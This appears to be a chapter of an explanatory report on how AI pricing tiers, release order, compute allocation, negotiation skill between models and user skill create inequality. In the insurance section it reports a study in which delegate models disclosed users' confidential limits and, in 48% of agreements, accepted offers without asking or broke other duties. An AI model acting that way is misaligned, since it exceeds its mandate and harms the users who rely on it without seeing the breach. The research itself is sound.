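OpenAI sells its fastest mode, Ultrafast, only on the $500 plan, and subscribers to the $100 and $200 plans cannot unlock it by buying credits. An Ultrafast task uses eight times as much of the plan's allowance as a standard one, so even $500 subscribers have to choose between speed and quantity. An allowance that would cover 80 standard tasks covers ten in Ultrafast. Anthropic charges developers twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed, which would raise the cost of the $24 attempt to $48.

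The benefit of the faster mode depends on how long the rest of the task takes. If an agent works for 50 minutes and its user then spends an hour checking the result, the faster mode cuts the agent's time to 20 minutes and the total from 110 minutes to 80. The user pays twice as much to save 27% of the time. Someone whose agent deals with another agent, with no person in between, would save the full 60%.

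Paying for a faster agent is not worthwhile for a housing allowance application due next month. Speed could decide who gets a flat if the landlord reads only the first ten applications, but that advantage lasts only until the other applicants pay for speed too.

### Dots and the wait for cheaper plans

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on AI agents, in September 2026 for subscribers who paid at least $100 a month. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that the company tested them with selected Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December, a little over two months after the launch, it opened them to everyone on the $20 Plus plan.

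OpenAI gave two reasons for the order of release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company regards Pro subscribers as eager early adopters who could help it make the product more reliable. The second reason was that Dots used a lot of computing. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had said a month earlier that wider release would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI has since begun sending some of the agents' tasks to models that need less computing than GPT-6 Astra. One of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks in OpenAI's evaluation.

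Both reasons are plausible, and those who waited benefited somewhat from the delay, because other people discovered the faults of a product that can spend money and send email. But the delay also gave the higher tier a two-month head start. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a Dot to watch for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. In October, a tenant on the $100 plan could have had a Dot doing this day and night, while a tenant on the $20 plan who wanted the same apartment could not. Access also depended on location, since people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland could not get Dots on any plan until December.

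Developers often release new products first to subscribers on their more expensive plans. OpenAI brought Codex to its higher tiers first, in May 2025, and Anthropic promises Max subscribers priority access to its newest models and features. When Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock, it planned to begin with Ultra subscribers in the United States. Because developers release new models and features every few weeks, people on the cheaper plans may always be some way behind, even if each product reaches them within two months. Early users also have more time to practise.

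### Falling prices and the "token divide"

Others expect falling prices to make most of these differences unimportant soon. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the strongest models' capability at a sixth of the cost. At that ratio, a task that costs $24 with one of the strongest models would cost $4 with a mid-tier model, so a user could make six attempts for the same price. However, the overall 90% figure does not show how often either model would succeed at a particular job.

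Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* (2026) that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to "intelligence itself".

Organisations respond to lower prices by using much more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If a company's token use grew 25-fold while its price per token fell to a sixth, it would spend about four times as much as before. According to Fortune (2026), Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and has reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, which is 75 times the price of a $20 plan. An Nvidia vice president said that computing for his team cost far more than its employees did. Few households could match spending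 on this scale, however low the price per token.

Whether they need to depends on the task. If an insurance appeal takes a fixed amount of work, far more people can afford one when the price falls from $24 to $4, and Uber's higher spending doesn't matter to Sally. The falling-price argument seems right for this kind of task, and the free plans of 2028 may well handle what a $100 plan handles now. In a contest such as the one for the flat, a price cut that helps both sides equally leaves their odds unchanged. A price cut can also widen the gap if only one side has the staff, the data and enough work to use the additional agents.

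Earlier technologies offer precedents for both views. Asia Times (2026) points out that email, broadband and the BlackBerry phone all began as privileges of business users before such technology spread to nearly everyone, but argues that a shortage of computing will prevent a repeat. Dots are a small counterexample, since greater efficiency helped cut their price from $100 to $20 within a season. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) compares AI to electricity. By 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had power but only about 10% of farms did, because private utilities saw little profit in wiring scattered customers. Closing the gap took years of federal loans. The comparison is weaker on costs, because an agent costs its developer about the same to run for a farmer as for a banker if both have a connection. It holds better for incentives, since a company short of computing has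 good reason to serve the banker first if he pays five times as much.

### Who gets capacity when there is not enough

AI companies can run short of computing at busy times, and their pricing plans already determine who waits. OpenAI gives Plus subscribers priority but warns that their message caps may tighten when demand is high. Anthropic gives priority to Max, Ultra and business customers, but not to free users or those who pay $20. Its largest customers, who buy through its sales staff, can also get better terms by committing to spend a certain amount. This is a reasonable business practice, because a company that knows its future revenue can order computing in advance. Anthropic also offers nonprofits discounts on its business plans, but it has no standing discount for individuals.

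Application developers also worry that the company selling them a model may compete with them. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose barring model companies from using unjust differences in price, speed or quality of service to hold back competitors.

In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposed another way to divide computing. He promises free versions that billions of people can use and a "dynamic auction" for those who want to pay for more. He expects the auction to give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

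The uniform-price auction is a familiar design that fits this description. The highest bidders win, and they all pay the same price, which is the highest losing bid. Suppose Meta has ten hours of agent time to sell one evening. Five individuals want an hour each and bid $40, $18, $12, $5 and $2. A software company wants eight hours and bids $15 for each. The people who bid $40 and $18 win an hour each, and the company wins its eight. They all pay $12 an hour, and the other three people get nothing. If the company had not bid, all five individuals would have won an hour at whatever minimum price Meta set.

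The person who bid $40 benefits from the auction. Her appeal may be due at midnight. Under the present system, she might have reached her cap or had to wait behind subscribers to a $100 plan. With the auction, she can buy one urgent hour for $12 without a subscription. An auction lets a small customer's urgent task go ahead of a large customer's routine work, which monthly tiers do badly. People who can wait should also gain, because the price will probably fall at night, when companies' demand is lower.

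An auction disadvantages people who have urgent tasks but little money, because it measures the value of an hour by what someone will pay for it. The man who bid $5 may also have an appeal due at midnight, and $5 may be all he can spare. The software company's eighth hour goes ahead of his appeal because the company has more money, and the bids don't show whose need is greater. Zuckerberg's claim about collective value would be close to right if people had similar incomes, but they don't, so the auction favours rich people's minor wishes over poor people's serious ones.

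Prices that change by the hour also make budgeting harder, particularly when an agent's consumption varies widely from one run to the next. Large companies can protect themselves with long-term contracts or software that bids for them, but a small business might find that its usual work suddenly costs three times as much.

Other ways to share scarce capacity also disadvantage some people. A queue favours those with time to spare, and equal caps ignore urgency. Meta could give everyone a few priority hours a month and auction the rest, which would have let the man who bid $5 file his appeal. Unless Meta sets computing aside for the free version before the auction starts, free users will get only what the bidders leave, and their agents will slow down or stop at the busiest times.

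## What happens when a stronger agent bargains with a weaker one

When two agents haggle over a price, whatever one user gains, the other loses, so a better agent can give its user a positional advantage. In experiments that set stronger models against weaker ones, the stronger model usually got better terms. The size of the advantage depended on which model was selling, who had made the models, and whether they bargained over anything besides price.

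### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat channels, and their users could not step in. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

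Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once and did not tell the staff how they differed. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Because models were assigned at random, better goods or shrewder owners are unlikely to explain a gap between Opus users and Haiku users.

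Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid an average of $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps were about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. If the two models bargained equally well, gaps this large would arise by chance about 3% and 1.5% of the time, respectively. Some individual differences were much larger. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller, and $38 when Haiku did.

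Opus users also completed about two more deals each, which slightly complicates the price estimates. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of the price gap may come from Opus being better at finding promising deals rather than from haggling.

A user who gains $2.50 a trade by using Opus instead of Haiku would need eight trades a month to cover the upgrade from Anthropic's free plan to its $20 monthly plan.

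Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on price. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

In *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, Anthropic staff in six offices sent agents to trade books, and the company then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents' main weakness was how little information they had about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

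### Losses that people did not notice

After Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

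Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The evidence is suggestive but thin. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the usual test to rule out chance, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. People were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and getting the bike they wanted probably mattered more to them than $2.50. On the fairness scale, complaints in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

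Such losses would be harder to notice in real life than in the survey. The participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, so the bike's owner could compare $65 with $38. An ordinary seller would see only the $38 and might be pleased to have sold a broken bike. This matters because competition improves products only where customers can tell good ones from bad. Users will complain or switch agents over a wrongly booked flight, but they have no particular reason to do either if they can't tell that their agent always pays 12% too much.

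The participants differed from typical customers because they were volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues and spending money they had been given. At least one asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. Strangers with more at stake might push harder, which could widen the gap. They might also insist on approving each deal, which could narrow the gap if they knew roughly what things were worth.

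### Why the seller's model mattered more

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared a wider range of models, including several much weaker than Haiku 4.5. They tested nine models on 50 products, chosen at random from a set of 100 real products that ranged from electronics to cars and houses. Each model bargained with every other model and with itself, as both buyer and seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

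The seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

The likely reason is that a weak buyer had less to lose than a weak seller, which could give away its whole margin. When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides, the discount averaged only about 6%. A weak buyer facing that seller could lose little more than that discount unless it agreed to pay above the retail price. Some weaker models did so when their budgets were high, often after revealing them.

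The results fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 got a 3% discount from DeepSeek-R1, half what a strong buyer got, but it paid only 2% more as a result. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it gave a 17% discount and earned 14% less revenue. Its profit would fall by a larger percentage. If a product costs the seller $700, a 14% drop in price from $940 to $807 cuts the profit from $240 to $107. These comparisons rest on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and all the models are now old.

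Consumers are usually the buyers when they deal with companies, so the smaller figure seems more relevant to shopping. They are more exposed when they sell a used car or their own labour. Weak agents also made errors that would hurt poorer users most. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the models that did so least often, and overspending was more common when the budget was low.

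In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found a similar asymmetry between newer models. In their simulated supply chain, a buyer and a seller negotiate the number of units ordered and the total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The table gives the seller's share of the joint profit when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini took each role.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
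|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 58.1% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 64.8% | 62.1% |

GPT-5.2 did better as both seller and buyer. It made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did this partly by holding out longer before agreeing. Against GPT-5.2, sellers gained 14 percentage points by switching to the stronger model, but buyers gained only about three.

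The stronger model's advantage was less clear when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the joint profit when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% when it bought from those of OpenAI and Alibaba. Liang and Xu also told the agents how costly delay was for each side, and this affected the split far more than the choice of model did. Anthropic found no effect from aggressive instructions, but that result may not apply to every kind of briefing.

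### When both sides upgrade

Suppose a buyer and a seller can each pay $2 a trade for a better agent, which shifts $2.50 from the other side to its user, roughly what Opus gained in Project Deal. The table shows how much each side gains or loses compared with a trade in which neither upgrades.

| | Seller keeps the basic agent | Seller upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps the basic agent | Buyer $0, seller $0 | Buyer −$2.50, seller +$0.50 |
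| Buyer upgrades | Buyer +$0.50, seller −$2.50 | Buyer −$2, seller −$2 |

If the seller keeps the basic agent, the buyer gains 50 cents by upgrading. If the seller upgrades, upgrading still saves the buyer 50 cents, because the buyer loses $2 instead of $2.50. The seller faces the same choice, so both upgrade, the two transfers cancel, and each ends up $2 worse off. The $4 goes to the AI companies. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by upgrading whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither upgraded.

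Someone who cannot afford the upgrade loses $2.50, which is more than either side loses in this race. If the upgrade costs only ten cents, two upgraded traders lose ten cents each, but a trader without it still loses $2.50. Falling prices can make the race nearly harmless for those who take part, but they don't help someone whose plan excludes the better model.

The transfers may not cancel exactly when both sides upgrade. They nearly did in Project Deal, where upgrading both agents would have raised the price by 23 cents. In the supply-chain experiment, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 on both sides raised the seller's share from 58% to 62%, so buyers would have paid for a better agent and ended up with a smaller share.

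### Deals that create value

The payoff table assumes that a better agent changes only the price, but many negotiations involve several terms that matter more to one side than the other. Suppose a two-year lease would gain a landlord $600 and cost the tenant $100 in lost flexibility, while a parking space would be worth $500 to the tenant and the landlord could otherwise let it for $100. If their agents trade the longer lease for the parking space, the landlord is $500 better off and the tenant $400. Agents that argue only about the rent miss this combined gain of $900.

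Value of this kind can make the race worthwhile for both sides. Suppose each $2 upgrade shifts $2.50 to the side that buys it and also creates $3 of new value, which the two sides share equally. If both upgrade, the transfers cancel, and each side receives $3 of new value and pays $2, ending up $1 better off. They would break even if each upgrade created $2 of new value. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer still loses $1, because her $1.50 share of the new value is less than the $2.50 shifted to the seller.

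Better models seem to find more of this value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses, including a job offer with several terms. Pairs of trained students reached 87% of the greatest possible joint gain, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%, so the model that got better prices in Project Deal was not especially good at finding terms that suited both sides.

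In the supply-chain study, the size of the order determines the joint profit, and the payment determines how the two parties split it. Pairs of the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit, while pairs of the weakest captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party, while the strongest never did.

A party with a weaker agent can benefit from facing a stronger one if their joint profit grows enough. Suppose two weak agents earn $910 of a possible $1,000 and split it evenly, so each side gets $455. If one side switches to a stronger agent and the joint profit rises to $989, the other side earns more than before as long as it keeps more than about 46%. But when GPT-5.2 bargained with GPT-5-mini, their joint profit was about the same as when each model bargained with a copy of itself. Between these two fairly good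 models, the stronger one's gain therefore came almost entirely out of the weaker one's share.

Some value comes from completing a trade at all. The two extra deals that Opus users made in Project Deal probably also benefited the people they traded with, since either agent could have refused.

### How the gap can shrink

Training can improve an agent's bargaining without a larger or more expensive model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model as a buyer by rewarding it for the share of the possible savings it captured. Before training, the model tended to open with an offer close to its budget. It soon learned to start very low, which led to a period of deadlocks, and then to support its low offers with persuasion. The trained model captured more savings than models over ten times its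 size.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, compared AI models acting as sellers in negotiations over contracts with seven to ten terms. Gemma 4 12B, a model that anyone can download, scored 0.525 before any bargaining training, on a scale where 1 is the seller's best possible contract. Two far more powerful commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.515 and 0.504. Training raised Gemma's score to 0.601. A smaller trained version roughly matched the commercial models and could run on a single graphics card. Larger Gemma models still did better than smaller ones, and the comparison with the commercial models was exploratory, but it suggests that a high subscription price does not guarantee a good negotiator.

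Adding software to the model can help too. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues added modules that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round, weaker models improved most. In negotiations over several terms, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of 13 models, while the leading models gained little. A company could supply such software with a cheap agent, and the user would not need to know anything about negotiation.

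Companies can also use these methods, and a retailer that negotiates thousands of times a day has much more reason to pay for training than a household does. The methods could make cheap agents good bargainers, but whether consumers' agents catch up depends on whether someone trains them on consumers' behalf.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, although larger Gemini models tended to do better. But individual models still differ. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which had 18 recent models run a simulated online shop for a year, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range with suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Accepting the supplier's first quote would have kept 50%. A small business using Kimi would therefore have improved on the first quote by only about a third as much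 as one using Opus.

### People with no agent at all

Economic theory suggests that agents could also hurt people who do not have them. If some customers' agents avoid hidden fees, sellers may raise the advertised price for everyone to make up the lost revenue. Huang and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, using a simulated car-rental market in which language models played the six sellers and 200 renters. Half of the renters received an assistant, also a language model, that could cancel an unwanted add-on.

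Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers could not change their terms. Once sellers were able to respond, they raised daily rates and cut fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without an assistant paid an average of 38 cents a day more, on spending of about $100, and the margin of error included zero. An earlier forecast by Huang and Xiao, which assumed simpler sellers, had put this increase at $3.60. The fee cuts applied to everyone, so renters without assistants got some of the benefit.

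This is encouraging, but the simulated renters were unusually attentive. They read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field research has found that at most about 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. Sellers with less attentive customers might keep charging fees to people without assistants. Across seven versions of the market, those people were worse off in some and saved money in others, depending mainly on how the sellers set fees.

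### Insurance, hiring and law

Sally's appeal differs from the sale of a bike because her policy, the medical evidence and sometimes an independent reviewer determine what she is owed. We therefore can't infer much about her chances from a difference of a few dollars in haggling. The closest test of a case like hers is *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which had 17 open-weight models act for simulated people in disputes with insurers, hospital billing offices, landlords and others. The models could get a better offer by sharing the right evidence or escalating the case. When an institution falsely claimed that its offer was final, they escalated in 56% of cases.

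Keeping the user's limit secret mattered as much as bargaining well. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the possible gain for its user, but captured nothing when Liu added one sentence that revealed the user's limit. The models revealed this limit in 2% to 80% of cases. One told an internet provider that its client would settle for $145 or more, and got exactly $145. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the user, such as keeping her private information confidential or asking before accepting an offer. A user who sees only that her agent reached an agreement can't tell whether it broke a duty. Liu made the opponent exploit every disclosed limit, which current agents often fail to do, so users would probably lose less from a disclosure today. The loss could grow as insurers' agents improve.

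The job-offer exercises in *PieArena* apply to the stage of hiring after an employer has chosen someone. GPT-5 with the added software matched or outperformed trained business students in these exercises, so a candidate who dislikes negotiating could gain a lot from a good agent. Even a 2% difference on a $60,000 salary is $1,200 a year, and later pay rises may build on it. The exercises cannot show how agents affect who gets the job, because applicants compete with each other for it, much as they do for a flat.

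Legal settlements depend on what each side can expect if talks fail. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the agents' alternatives and the time pressure on them, and found that most models did not adapt to either. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. An agent like this might settle for too little when a tenant has an excellent case, or turn down a sensible offer when the case is poor. Newer models may judge their bargaining position better, but their results in price haggling would not show whether they do.

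None of these studies followed real disputes in which people could consult a lawyer, complain to a regulator or refuse to deal with the same company again. Those options would limit some of the losses that people noticed. Organisations also have an advantage that has little to do with the model they use. An insurer can try two agents on thousands of similar claims and see which settles for less, much as Anthropic compared its four markets. Sally has only one claim, so she cannot find out what a different agent would have got for her.

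## Why the same agent helps some users more than others

An insurer's lawyers would still have an advantage over a policyholder who had the same agent, because they know better what to ask for and can tell when its work is wrong. Researchers have run several experiments in which everyone used the same AI system. Beginners caught up with experts in some of them, while in others people who were already doing well pulled further ahead.

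### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023 and gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI business adviser. Owners used WhatsApp to message the adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more. The other owners got business training guides from the International Labour Organization. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, the experiment ran for twelve weeks, and the researchers repeatedly surveyed revenue and profit during that time.

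On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses started in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without the adviser, while those in the stronger half did about 15% better. These effects average to a gain of only about 2.5%, which is hard to detect when profits vary as much as they did here. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. If the adviser had no effect, a loss this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time and a gain this large about 9% of the time, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

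Weaker owners sent the adviser a median of nine messages and stronger owners eight, and both groups received similar advice. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to which suggestions people followed. Weaker owners tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising. If a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount halves her margin, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Stronger owners more often found ideas that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories in his cybercafe, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

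This explanation is plausible but less certain than the split itself. About 41% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business, and the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. But 55% of stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned them, so these tactics can't be bad for every business. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues instead thought the losses arose because weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems.

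The Kenyan experiment used GPT-4, which is more than three years old and much weaker than current models. It also had only the information that owners typed. An agent today could read a shop's sales records and might find that the shop cannot afford a discount. But if the owner agreed to a bad idea, the agent could also reprice everything in the shop within a minute. The experiment can't show whether the better information or the faster mistakes would matter more, because its adviser could only give advice.

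### When beginners gain most

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found the opposite pattern in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became both faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so its suggestions could help beginners pick up habits that would otherwise take months to learn, but experts had less to learn from them.

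Otis and colleagues think the results differ because support workers received mostly useful suggestions, while business owners received a mix of good and bad ones. Suppose an adviser makes five suggestions, one of which would raise profit by 15% while the other four would each cut it by 5%. An owner who can spot the good one gains 15%, while an owner who picks at random loses 1% on average. If all five would instead raise profit by between 2% and 6%, an owner who picks at random would gain 4% on average, and one who picks the best would gain only two points more.

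Delegating a whole job to an agent also involves much that getting help with a single task does not. A support worker's employer has already decided which customers to serve, what counts as a solved problem and who checks the work, but a shopkeeper with an agent has to decide these things herself.

An agent can still narrow the gap between users in how well the work gets done. Suppose a beginner picks a worthwhile job half the time and does it well 60% of the time, while an expert does each 90% of the time. Their chances of a good result are 30% and 81%. If both use an agent that does any job well 95% of the time, those chances rise to 48% and 86%. The beginner gains 18 percentage points and the expert gains five.

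Agents remove most of the difference in how well people execute jobs, but differences in judgement become more valuable when bad choices lose money and people can delegate more jobs. Suppose each worthwhile job earns $100 and each misguided one loses $100, ignoring mistakes in execution. A beginner who chooses worthwhile jobs half the time breaks even on average, however many she delegates. An expert who chooses them 90% of the time makes an average of $80 a job, or $800 if she runs ten agents on one job each.

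These skills might be called agent literacy: knowing which jobs to delegate, what to tell the agent, which actions to approve in advance and how to check the result. Sally's agent, for example, could not learn from the policy what the insurer had promised her by phone. She would have to know that the call mattered and mention it, or the agent would have to ask. Ordinary AI literacy is mostly about judging an answer before relying on it, but an agent may have sent an email or paid a bill before its user sees anything to judge.

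### Writing instructions for identical agents

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) tested how much a user's instructions matter when everyone wants the same thing. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent selling a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent buying it. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them would leave $4,000 to split. Participants' pay depended on how much of that $4,000 their agents won. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

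Identical agents with identical goals reached prices that varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale themselves. In Empiricrafting's interview *Alex Imas*, Imas explained that people often follow a social norm and split the difference, whereas agents did so only if their instructions told them to. Without that norm, a badly instructed agent could lose more than its user would have lost in person. At $19,000, the buyer keeps $3,000 of the saving and the seller keeps $1,000, and at $21,000 the shares are reversed.

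Imas and colleagues report that participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, although the agents had no information about their users. The content of the instructions apparently explained more, about 63%. Using better models made little difference. The researchers use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to write instructions that make an agent serve one's goals. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions*, some of the patterns by gender and personality were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so the people who do worse with agents may not be those who usually do worse when negotiating for themselves.

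In Project Deal, asking for hard bargaining made no detectable difference, but that was only one kind of request. Imas and colleagues measured every difference between whole sets of instructions. Claude also interviewed the Project Deal participants, which probably spared them much of the work of deciding what to write.

Imas describes the experiment as an "existence proof" and does not expect the agent economy to vary this much. A personal agent could pass the car sale to a specialised bargaining agent that already has a good strategy. The user would then need to supply only a few facts, such as her highest price and how soon she needs the car. This would remove much of the advantage of writing well, but only for tasks common enough for somebody to build a specialised agent.

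### Two different problems with AI tutors

In a 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, pupils used Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks in lessons led by teachers. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that their maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

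In *One Click Away*, Philip Oreopoulos and his co-author Low describe a different problem. Pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools had an AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy but seldom used it. They made small gains, similar to those of pupils who used the site without the tutor. They used the tutor too little for the results to show much about how well it teaches pupils who do use it.

Where pupils rarely use the tutor, as in Tennessee, a school could set aside lesson time for it. That would not solve the problem in Sierra Leone, where pupils were already using it. Weaker pupils there may need easier starting exercises or more of the teacher's attention. The two trials differ in country, product and length, so they do not prove that teachers made the difference. However, a tutor that helps only when pupils ask will probably miss many of those who need it.

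### Who uses AI, and for what

Outside experiments, use is very uneven. In September 2025, Anthropic compared countries' use of Claude with their working-age populations. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. In January 2026, Anthropic found that use was still higher in countries with higher income per person. Richer countries also have more office jobs and better internet connections, so income may not be the only cause.

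The gap in Claude use between countries has grown slightly, while the gap between American states has shrunk. Anthropic (2026) reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of the population-adjusted total in February, up from 45% three months earlier. The ten leading states' share fell from 40% to 38%. At the current pace, the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, compared with Anthropic's earlier estimate of two to five. These figures cover only Claude, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT or a local model may look further behind than it is.

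Large firms are also more likely than small ones to use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used some form of AI in 2024, compared with 11% of those with 10 to 49. These figures predate most of today's agents, and Eurostat counted a firm that used a single tool the same as one that had reorganised its work around AI.

Few statistics separate agents from chatbots. The best evidence comes from the June edition of Anthropic's index (Anthropic, 2026), which compares the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with its chat service and Cowork, its agent for office work. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code users also had Opus, then the stronger class of model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But people delegated more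 in Claude Code even when the model was the same, so the product itself seems to affect how much they delegate. Because Anthropic grouped Cowork with chat, the comparison probably understates the difference between agents and chatbots.

The same data suggest that people in well-paid work use more AI and also contribute more themselves. Anthropic matched conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks. Conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the lowest-paid third, and users took part in 1.5 times as many rounds. This is partly because well-paid work more often involves larger products, such as apps. If the extra rounds improve the result, a bigger token allowance alone would not give a low-paid worker the same benefit.

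Experience may also matter. Anthropic reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about three points among people doing the same narrow tasks, and about four after Anthropic also accounted for the model, purpose and country. The more experienced users were also less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction and more likely to refine the work with Claude.

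Practice is one possible explanation. Another is that people who found Claude useless gave up before six months, leaving a more successful group. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. If practice is the cause, a late start is a lasting disadvantage, because someone who gets an agent a year after her competitors also starts learning to use it a year later.

Anthropic's staff, who have good access to AI and plenty of practice with it, report saving much more time than other people do. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 59% of them said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Anthropic staff also have jobs that suit AI unusually well, so training other workers would probably not close the whole gap.

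### Barriers and choices

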